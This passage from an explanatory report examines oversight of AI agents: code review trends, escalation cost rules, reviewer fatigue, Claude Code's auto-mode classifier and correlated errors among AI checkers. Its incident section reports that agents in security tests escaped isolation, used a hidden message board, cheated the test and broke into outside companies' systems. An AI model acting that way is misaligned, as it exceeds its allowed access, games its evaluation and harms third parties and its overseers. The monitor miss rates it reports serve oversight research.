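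Code can work correctly and still do damage if it is needlessly complicated, because later changes take longer. An earlier study of open-source projects by some of the same researchers found that the coding tool Cursor brought a short-term gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than other code. The evidence on this slow damage is therefore mixed, and ten months is a short time to look for it.

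The company could learn more by having experienced engineers review a random sample of the changes it now merges without human review. If they found few faults, that would justify skipping human review much better than a flat revert rate does.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' code had become more common in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. However, in 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes receive either more or less independent review than people's changes, depending on whether this counts as a review or as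 checking one's own work.

### What reviewers now look at

Reviewers' accounts help explain why comments became scarcer. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of developers there in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and people who were struggling with review may have been more willing to answer.

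Of those who had reviewed code before AI tools became common, 71% agreed that they now focus more on high-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half also spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Their work had moved towards evaluative judgement.

Some interviewees welcomed this because automated tools handled the small mistakes, leaving them free to consider whether the design made sense. Others had simply run out of time to read everything. An employer who hears that reviewers now focus on design can't tell from this alone whether tools are handling the small mistakes or reviewers no longer have time to check for them.

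The most common complaint in the survey was that pull requests were too large. Nearly half of respondents said this was true at least half the time, and far more people thought the problem had become worse than thought it had improved. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Some of the pressure came from colleagues who, as one interviewee put it, "want an approval, they don't want a review".

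AI has also made it harder for reviewers to decide how closely to read a change. They used to judge this partly by who had written it, and they could read a careful colleague's work quickly. Now they may not know whether that colleague wrote the code, read it or just passed it on. One interviewee had started treating every pull request as though an intern had written it. Some authors can't help because they don't understand the change either. Among survey respondents, 49% said this happened more often than before AI, and 26% said it happened less often.

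A reviewer in this position has to work out what the author wanted before judging whether the code achieves it. Reviewers used to get part of this from the author's explanation, with almost no effort. An agent can therefore save its user an hour of writing but add part of that hour to a colleague's review, and a count of merged pull requests reflects only the time saved.

Survey respondents also reported some improvements, with fewer pull requests that had inadequate descriptions and fewer authors who ignored their comments. The interviewees were more negative on several of these points, perhaps because they reviewed more code and some worked on older programs that AI tools handle badly.

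Review also teaches people about the code, a benefit that revert rates don't measure, and part of that benefit seems to be disappearing. Among respondents, 62% agreed that exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said he was passing comments through to a language model instead of training an engineer. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

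### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues asked people which of 14 remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table shows the five that most people chose, followed by two that directly limit the work or add reviewers.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Chose it among the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
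| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Somebody writes down what the team knows about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready before anyone is asked to review it | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% |

The two most popular remedies move work back to the author. This is reasonable, since the author knows best what the change is for, but it takes time. At the company that doubled its output, developers were opening about 2.5 pull requests per active day by April 2026, so reviewing each one for 20 minutes would take about 50 minutes a day. That would reduce the number they could write, which might relieve the reviewers. However, an author rushing to meet a target is a poor substitute for a colleague who has no stake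 in finishing.

Ranking remedies by votes also favours those that many people have tried. Only 12% of respondents had experienced review training or sessions for sharing knowledge, yet 10% put them in their top two. People's opinion of a remedy is also not evidence that it catches more faults. Newman and colleagues measured what people found helpful and left effectiveness to later studies.

People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. Most respondents still said that AI had made their reviewing better and faster. Each person may well review faster and still fall behind if colleagues' output grows even faster. The section "How much of the checking can be handed to other AI systems?" covers how reliable automated reviewers are.

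### How long it took to notice harm

In software development, somebody at least expects to review the work, but when agents act outside the limits of their task, people may not learn until much later that there is anything to review. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in security tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests.

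The table lists the developer's discovery separately from public disclosure, because a company can find out quickly and say nothing, or take months to find out and then publish promptly. The first row covers earlier behaviour in OpenAI's research environment that turned out to be a warning sign.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
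| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | From May | Around 26 May | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Earliest case in April | 23–24 July | 30 July |

The dates for the first two rows come from OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and the next day investigators connected it to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the connection within a day, so nearly all of the delay came before the discovery.

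About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research. At a minute per message or file, seven people would have had to read day and night for the whole week to get through them all. But the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation.

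A company like OpenAI could have afforded seven readers, although the agents' full records would have taken far longer to read than their messages. The bigger problem was that the people in charge didn't know the messages mattered. An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a security test that were using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

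After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders shut it down and cancelled the agents' access. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or its significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. A test that asks agents to exploit security flaws produces suspicious activity by design, so an alert that would cause alarm at a bank could have seemed routine. The on-call staff had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because they could have stopped the test, but they didn't know enough to see why they should. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

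Outsiders have examined this earlier period much less closely. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of who noticed what in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which missed the signs.

Late discovery also gave the behaviour time to spread. OpenAI kept training models while the first message board existed, and agents based on one of those models set up a new board on 8 July. They may have learned to do this in training, though this isn't proven. Leaving records unreviewed can therefore matter even when nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

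The delay was much longer at Anthropic. The earliest of its three incidents happened in April, so it went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, after learning of OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

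The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). They included only three incidents, so a person reading runs at random would have had to read about 29,000 for an even chance of finding one. Anthropic found the incidents so quickly that software must have done much of the searching. The evidence was already in the records, and a search could find it within two days, so most of the delay came from nobody having looked.

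An overseer can't count on the victim to raise the alarm either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those incidents might have stayed hidden for longer. Nobody can calculate a typical delay from these cases because they exclude incidents that are still undiscovered. The true average is probably longer than the average for known cases.

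### Less review without a decision

Some organisations have written down how much people should review, so others can argue with their rules. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human code review. They also cite guidelines from the Debian software project that require human review of every pull request.

The company that doubled its output had a target for pull requests, but nobody there appears to have decided that a third of them should be merged without human review. The company later began approving some changes automatically, after automated review had already overtaken human review. At OpenAI, the on-call staff decided how to handle one alert, but they had neither the authority nor the information to decide how much unexplained behaviour the company would tolerate. Anthropic kept records of its tests but searched them for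 this kind of incident only after a competitor's announcement.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that nobody reads. An organisation that runs agents could likewise limit how long the agents' records go unsearched.

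## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

Companies that decide in advance what people will review have to choose which of their agents' actions are worth a person's time. Our programmer can check 240 of her agents' 2,400 tool calls in an afternoon, and approving a change to a button leaves her less time to check a deletion. An escalation is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes by taking her attention away from other actions.

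### A rule for escalation

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has probability p of doing harm, and the harm would cost L. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is pL. If a reviewer would stop a harmful action with probability r, the expected loss after review is p(1 − r)L. Review therefore saves the difference, which is prL. It costs the delay while the agent waits (D) and the value of the reviewer's time (V). The agent should escalate when

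p × L × r > D + V

The table applies the rule to three kinds of action, with invented numbers. The programmer's time is worth £60 an hour, and she stops half of the harmful actions she reviews.

| Action | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Saving from review | Delay and review time | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file with a saved earlier version | 2% | £20 | £0.20 | £1.50 | No |
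| Deletion of 4,000 shared customer accounts | 5% | £20,000 | £500 | £20 | Yes |
| Payment of £200 to a known supplier | 1% | £200 | £1 | £3 | No |
| Payment of £20,000 to the same supplier | 1% | £20,000 | £100 | £3 | Yes |

If a file edit is bad, she loses only the 20 minutes it takes to restore the earlier version. The deletion is worth reviewing even if she has to phone a colleague about the accounts. Reviewing a £600 payment saves as much as it costs, so the firm could set a spending limit of £600.

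The value of a reviewer's time is easy to underestimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, values reviewers' time at their hourly rate. This is reasonable if a company can hire more reviewers. But the programmer can't get more time before five o'clock, so a minute of her time is worth the harm she could prevent by checking something else. If that is £10 a minute, a three-minute payment review costs £30, and the spending limit should rise to £6,000.

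Some published rules don't account for the reviewer's mistakes. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the agent escalates when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 98% sure. This is the same rule with no separate cost for delay and with r set to 1, because the paper treats the person's answer as correct by definition.

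*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a senior one, and includes the senior agent's reliability in the decision to ask. A senior agent that is right 90% of the time isn't worth asking about an answer that is already 95% likely to be right, even if the help is free, because the senior agent is more likely to be wrong. The same applies to a person who takes over an agent's work instead of only approving or refusing it.

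### When the reviewer gets tired

A tired reviewer stops fewer harmful actions, so each escalation prevents less harm on average. If the programmer's detection rate fell from 17% to 5% over the afternoon, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the smallest payment worth reviewing would rise from about £1,800 to about £6,000.

The payments would be just as risky. A £5,000 payment with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £50 at any time of day, and by late afternoon her review hardly reduces it. If the payment can wait, she should leave it until morning or pass it to a colleague who is fresh.

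Reviews can also make later reviews worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan, an independent researcher, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counts the last two groups as dangerous. The simulation has four steps:

1. A guard, which is software that screens actions, gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest.
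2. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately. The others go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold raises the share of actions escalated.
3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. Her reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review, to a minimum of 0.2. After ℓ reviews it is max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).
4. The simulation adds the dangerous actions that the guard let run to those that the reviewer missed.

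With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 50% by the 50th review and 20% by the 65th. Turan tried three capacities and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
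| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At the best escalation rate for a capacity of 25, the reviewer sees 80 actions. Escalating everything adds 45 that the guard rated less risky. She catches a few more dangerous actions among those 45, but she is more tired when she reaches the other 80 and misses more of the dangerous ones there.

The value of the reviewer's time should include this loss of attention. Suppose she has reached her capacity and 30 more requests will arrive that day, each with an expected harm of £5. If one extra review lowers her reliability on all 30 by 0.02, it adds 30 × £5 × 0.02 = £3 of expected harm, which equals the original cost of the payment review.

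Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also optimistic. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulated guard couldn't refuse an action by itself, whereas a real guard could block an obviously destructive command without using anyone's attention.

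The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the low-risk ones couldn't tire her before the important decisions. Under the same fatigue curve, escalating everything would then be the safest policy. The danger of escalating too much therefore applies mainly to approval prompts, which arrive while agents are working. Someone who audits finished work can sort it by risk and stop when she gets tired.

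Judging the guard's scores also requires a standard, and reviewers may not share one. The kappa of 0.52 mentioned earlier came from three AI personas that stood in for human reviewers. The cautious and strict-compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but the pragmatic persona agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the 125 actions safe to run, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

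These attitudes to risk would lead to very different workloads. A reviewer who checked everything the pragmatic persona did not consider safe would have 38 reviews, and with a capacity of 25 she would still be 74% reliable at the end. The cautious persona's standard would give her 80 reviews and leave her 20% reliable. The personas disagree partly because they were meant to differ, and people might agree more or less than they do. The section "Whose values do these judgements carry?" covers people's disagreements about harm.

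### Learning to defer

Turan takes the main ideas from research on learning to defer, which studies when a classifier should hand a case to a person. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest approach to Chow's 1970 work, in which a classifier passes the cases it is unsure about to a person. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person would do on those cases. They proposed learning to defer, which takes account of the person's errors as well as the classifier's.

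People with limited time should take the cases where they improve the result most. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the classifier has a 60% chance of being right and she has a 90% chance. On the second, the chances are 50% and 70%. She should take the first case, even though the classifier is more likely to be wrong on the second, because she raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points on the first and only 20 on the second.

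Alves and colleagues built DeCCaF, a system that makes such choices for a whole team. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns the cases to maximize the number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit for the period. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts and synthetic bank-account applications, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

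The tests required each analyst, and the classifier, to take about a tenth of the cases, so they show the benefit of choosing who gets which case but not how many cases should go to people. DeCCaF also assumes that an analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first.

FALCON, a system described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption and tracks how many cases a person has already handled. The simulated person's performance improves briefly as she warms up, then declines, slowly at first and then faster, until it reaches a minimum. FALCON learns by trial and error when to send her a case, within set limits on her share of the work. It may give her a hard image early in the day and leave an equally hard one to the classifier when she is tired.

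Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including colon tissue and everyday objects, usually in sequences of 100. Averaged over every division of work between the person and the classifier, FALCON's accuracy was between 0.9 and 3 percentage points higher than that of the best of four existing methods. In a further test on everyday objects, its lead was 5 points when the simulated person tired rapidly but less than 1 point when her performance stayed high. Tracking fatigue is therefore worthwhile only if people's performance drops substantially as they tire.

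Real fatigue may be milder than Turan assumes. Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a fatigue curve based on radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. They lost about 0.12 percentage points per review, compared with two points in Turan's simulation. At the radiologists' rate, each extra review would reduce detection in later reviews far less, so a company could escalate many more actions before further escalation became counterproductive.

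The people in this test were still simulated. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and doesn't model recovery during a session, so it can't be used to schedule breaks.

### Rules for everyday use

Most organisations won't estimate three quantities for every tool call. They can use simpler rules, each based on something that is easier to observe.

An obvious rule is to ask a person before any action that nobody can undo. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for how agents contact people, requires approval for actions such as deleting a database or transferring funds. At the rate Anthropic estimated, only about 19 of the programmer's 2,400 calls would be irreversible, so she could spend five minutes on each. But it is hard to decide which actions count as reversible. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have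 been enough in only 35. A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made.

A spending limit is just as easy to apply, but an agent can stay under a £600 limit while making 50 payments of £500. The limit therefore needs to cover the day's total as well as each payment. Some harms, such as a breach of privacy, are also hard to measure in money.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines rules like these, so that an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. Under this combined rule, an email that can't be unsent would need approval even if a mistake in it would hardly matter. Multiplying the chance of harm by its size avoids such unnecessary requests. The rule also doesn't account for how many requests the reviewer has already had.

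Escalating decisions when an agent is unsure works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Answers went to a reviewer when the system's stated confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

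Without review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers (147 of the 375 in the final test) but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's (111). Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, so about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

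Both systems exceeded the 76% target, with Sonnet 5 reaching 85.6% and GPT-5.4 reaching 82.8%, so each could have met it with less review. Sonnet 5 still achieved more than GPT-5.4 with less review. It could also have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right about 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and the researchers found no workable threshold short of reviewing all its answers.

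Confidence is also the wrong measure for some decisions. The agent that wants to delete old accounts may be 99% sure that this will make searches faster, and it may be right, but the harm comes from something it wasn't asked to consider.

In 56 of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues traced the fault to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a restart. Reviewing a whole plan can catch this kind of mistake before the agent starts.

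Random sampling is a poor way to stop harmful actions but a good way to estimate how common they are. If the programmer checks 45 calls chosen at random from 2,400, she has about a 2% chance of seeing any particular harmful one. If 0.5% of calls are harmful, she will find none on about four afternoons in five. But if she checks 600 randomly chosen calls and finds nothing harmful, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, provided she recognises every harmful call she checks. If she recognises only half of them, she can only be confident that the rate is below 1%.

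Chatrath and colleagues used a random sample for a similar purpose. They chose each system's threshold using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. One system, GLM-5.2, appeared to meet the target, with 76.2% reliability and people reviewing 10.9% of its answers. But with only 375 test questions, its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%, so they didn't accept it.

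The programmer can combine several of these rules within her four hours. Reviewing ten plans for ten minutes each takes 100 minutes, and checking 19 irreversible actions for five minutes each takes 95. This leaves 45 minutes for random checks of everything else. She would see only about 3% of the tool calls, but they would include the ones most likely to cause permanent damage. No experiment has tested this division of time, and she would also need breaks.

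### When nobody knows the chance of harm

The escalation rule depends on a probability that people often can't estimate, especially for rare and serious harms. A firm may have thousands of records of file edits but none of an agent deleting its customer accounts. *Act or Escalate?* proves that costs rise if an agent consistently overestimates or underestimates its chance of being right. For example, suppose an agent reports a 99% chance of being right when its real chance is 96%, and an error costs 50 times as much as a review. The agent will skip the review, even though the expected loss from acting is twice the cost of the review.

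A rough estimate of the chance of harm is often enough. Rearranging the rule shows that review becomes worthwhile when this chance exceeds (D + V)/(L × r). For the deletion in the table, the threshold is £20/(£20,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. The programmer may not know whether the chance of harm is 1% or 10%, but she should review the deletion in either case. For the file edit, the threshold is 15%, so she can let it run unless she has a particular reason to worry. For the £200 payment, it is 3%. She could find it hard to judge whether the chance of harm is above that, but a wrong decision about whether to review would cost only a few pounds.

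Weighing the cost of a review against the expected harm doesn't work for extreme harms. If an action could cause £10 million of damage and a review costs £20, the review is worthwhile at a probability of one in 250,000. Nobody can tell whether the probability for an ordinary command is above or below that level. To be confident from random sampling that it was below, an overseer would need about 750,000 checks without finding any harm. If she escalated every action that might conceivably be so damaging, she would soon have far more requests than she could read carefully.

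In such cases it is better to reduce the size of the harm than to estimate its probability. If the agent works on a copy of the customer database and deletes something, the programmer only has to make another copy. This protects the real accounts from mistakes that nobody foresaw, and she doesn't have to catch those mistakes while the agent works. She still has to decide which changes to transfer to the real database, but she can do that once, after the agent has finished.

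## How much of the checking can be handed to other AI systems?

An agent can work on a copy of a database to protect the original, but it can't email a customer or release a program that way. Those actions have to be checked as they happen, and people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. In Claude Code, software now does most of this checking by default through auto mode, which was released on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In October, Anthropic announced that a similar automated check would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

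### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions run without further checks. These include reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, which version control can undo. Users can add narrow permissions, such as running a code formatter, but auto mode ignores permissions that would allow almost any command.

Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent, go to a classifier, which is a language model instructed to allow or block each action. Anthropic runs it in two steps. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs at once. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second step seldom runs.

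The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A plausible explanation therefore can't sway it the way it can sway a human reviewer. Leaving out the results also keeps the classifier from reading malicious instructions in a web page or file, and a separate program scans the results for these before the agent reads them. But if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier perform worse on cases of overreach, and that removing the user's messages made it block things users had plainly asked for.

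In a subagent's records, the main agent's instructions look like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the work comes back, but then it only attaches a warning.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The programmer may never learn of the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking her.

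### The price of fewer false alarms

Anthropic measured both steps on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and recheck | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

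The recheck reviews only actions that the filter flagged, and it can clear them. It can therefore reduce false alarms but not misses, and it adds a miss whenever it clears an overreaching action. The figures imply that it cleared about 95% of the harmless calls it reviewed and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

Suppose these rates held for the programmer's 2,400 calls, 12 of them harmful. The filter alone would block about 200 harmless calls, nearly one a minute, and miss about one harmful call. With the recheck, auto mode would block only about ten harmless calls but miss two harmful ones. Without the recheck, her agents would together reach 20 blocks in under half an hour, and if Claude Code counted blocks across all her agents, she would soon be answering prompts again.

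The reasoning in the second step seems to help separate harmful actions from harmless ones, as well as raising the threshold for blocking. The sensitivity measure used earlier for people searching images, d′, rises from about 2.9 for the filter to 3.6 for both steps. This comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless actions came from different collections. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

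In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but made an error of evaluative judgement, treating something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and approving one action doesn't approve the next one like it. Our programmer's request for a faster database plainly doesn't cover deleting accounts, though if she had asked for a tidier database, a colleague might have found the case hard too. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

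Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

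Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions in material that agents read could hijack them. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so it is hard to tell from this test how much protection auto mode adds.

### Real sessions in both modes

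Tests like these can't measure how much harm users suffer in practice. Anthropic came closer by comparing flagged sessions, and found serious harm that the user hadn't requested in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

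Anthropic's safety system had already flagged the sessions as suspicious, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use. If the system flagged minor matters more readily in one mode than in the other, that alone would lower that mode's percentage.

Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but switches out of it to verify each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Choices like his could explain the whole gap.

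Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and in 2% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode people use. If 54% of the manual sessions and 5% of the auto mode sessions involve live systems, the overall rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. These match the rates Anthropic found, even though neither mode is safer in this example.

The true difference in how people choose may be smaller. Other differences could also hide a benefit of auto mode. For example, its sessions may run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic could learn more by assigning the mode at random, or by comparing sessions in which the same people worked on the same systems.

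### When checkers make the same mistakes

A company worried about missing harmful actions could add a second checker and block any action that either one flags. Suppose each checker misses 10% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first misses 100. If the second is as good at catching those 100 as any others, it misses ten of them, so 1% of the harmful actions get through.

But the cases the first checker misses are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 look harmless to both checkers, and each checker independently misses 50 of the other 950. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss the 50 difficult cases and about three others, or 5.3%. Adding the second checker therefore cuts the number of misses by about half instead of nine-tenths.

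In general, if both checkers miss a share p of harmful actions and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that both checkers miss exactly the same actions.

Several studies have measured how often AI models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, weaker models got marks that were too high, because wrong answers counted as right whenever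 the marking model had made the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Here that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), so the three judges carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

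Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member alone (71.8%). Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are open to dispute.

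The table shows what such correlations would mean for two checkers that each miss 10% of harmful actions.

| Correlation of errors | Judges with a similar correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (independent errors) | 1.0% |
| 0.07 | One leading model and one small open-weight model | 1.6% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from small open-weight models | 2.9% |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine models | 4.5% |
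| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 6.0% |
| 1 | None (identical errors) | 10% |

None of these studies tested dangerous commands, so the last column illustrates the problem and doesn't estimate the miss rate of any real system.

Some companies try to make their checkers more independent. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, describes using one agent to write code and another to audit it. A third agent, which uses a different model and isn't told that an agent wrote the code, searches for security flaws. Giving the checker a separate task may well help, and it means no agent has to check its own work.

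Changing the supplier may help less than he hopes. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's main test, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for those from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, which anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07, but small models make more mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 judges voted correctly on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got 93.3% right on their own. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A company therefore has to test a combination on cases with known answers before relying on it.

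### AI help for human reviewers

AI systems can also point out possible faults and leave the decision to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly.

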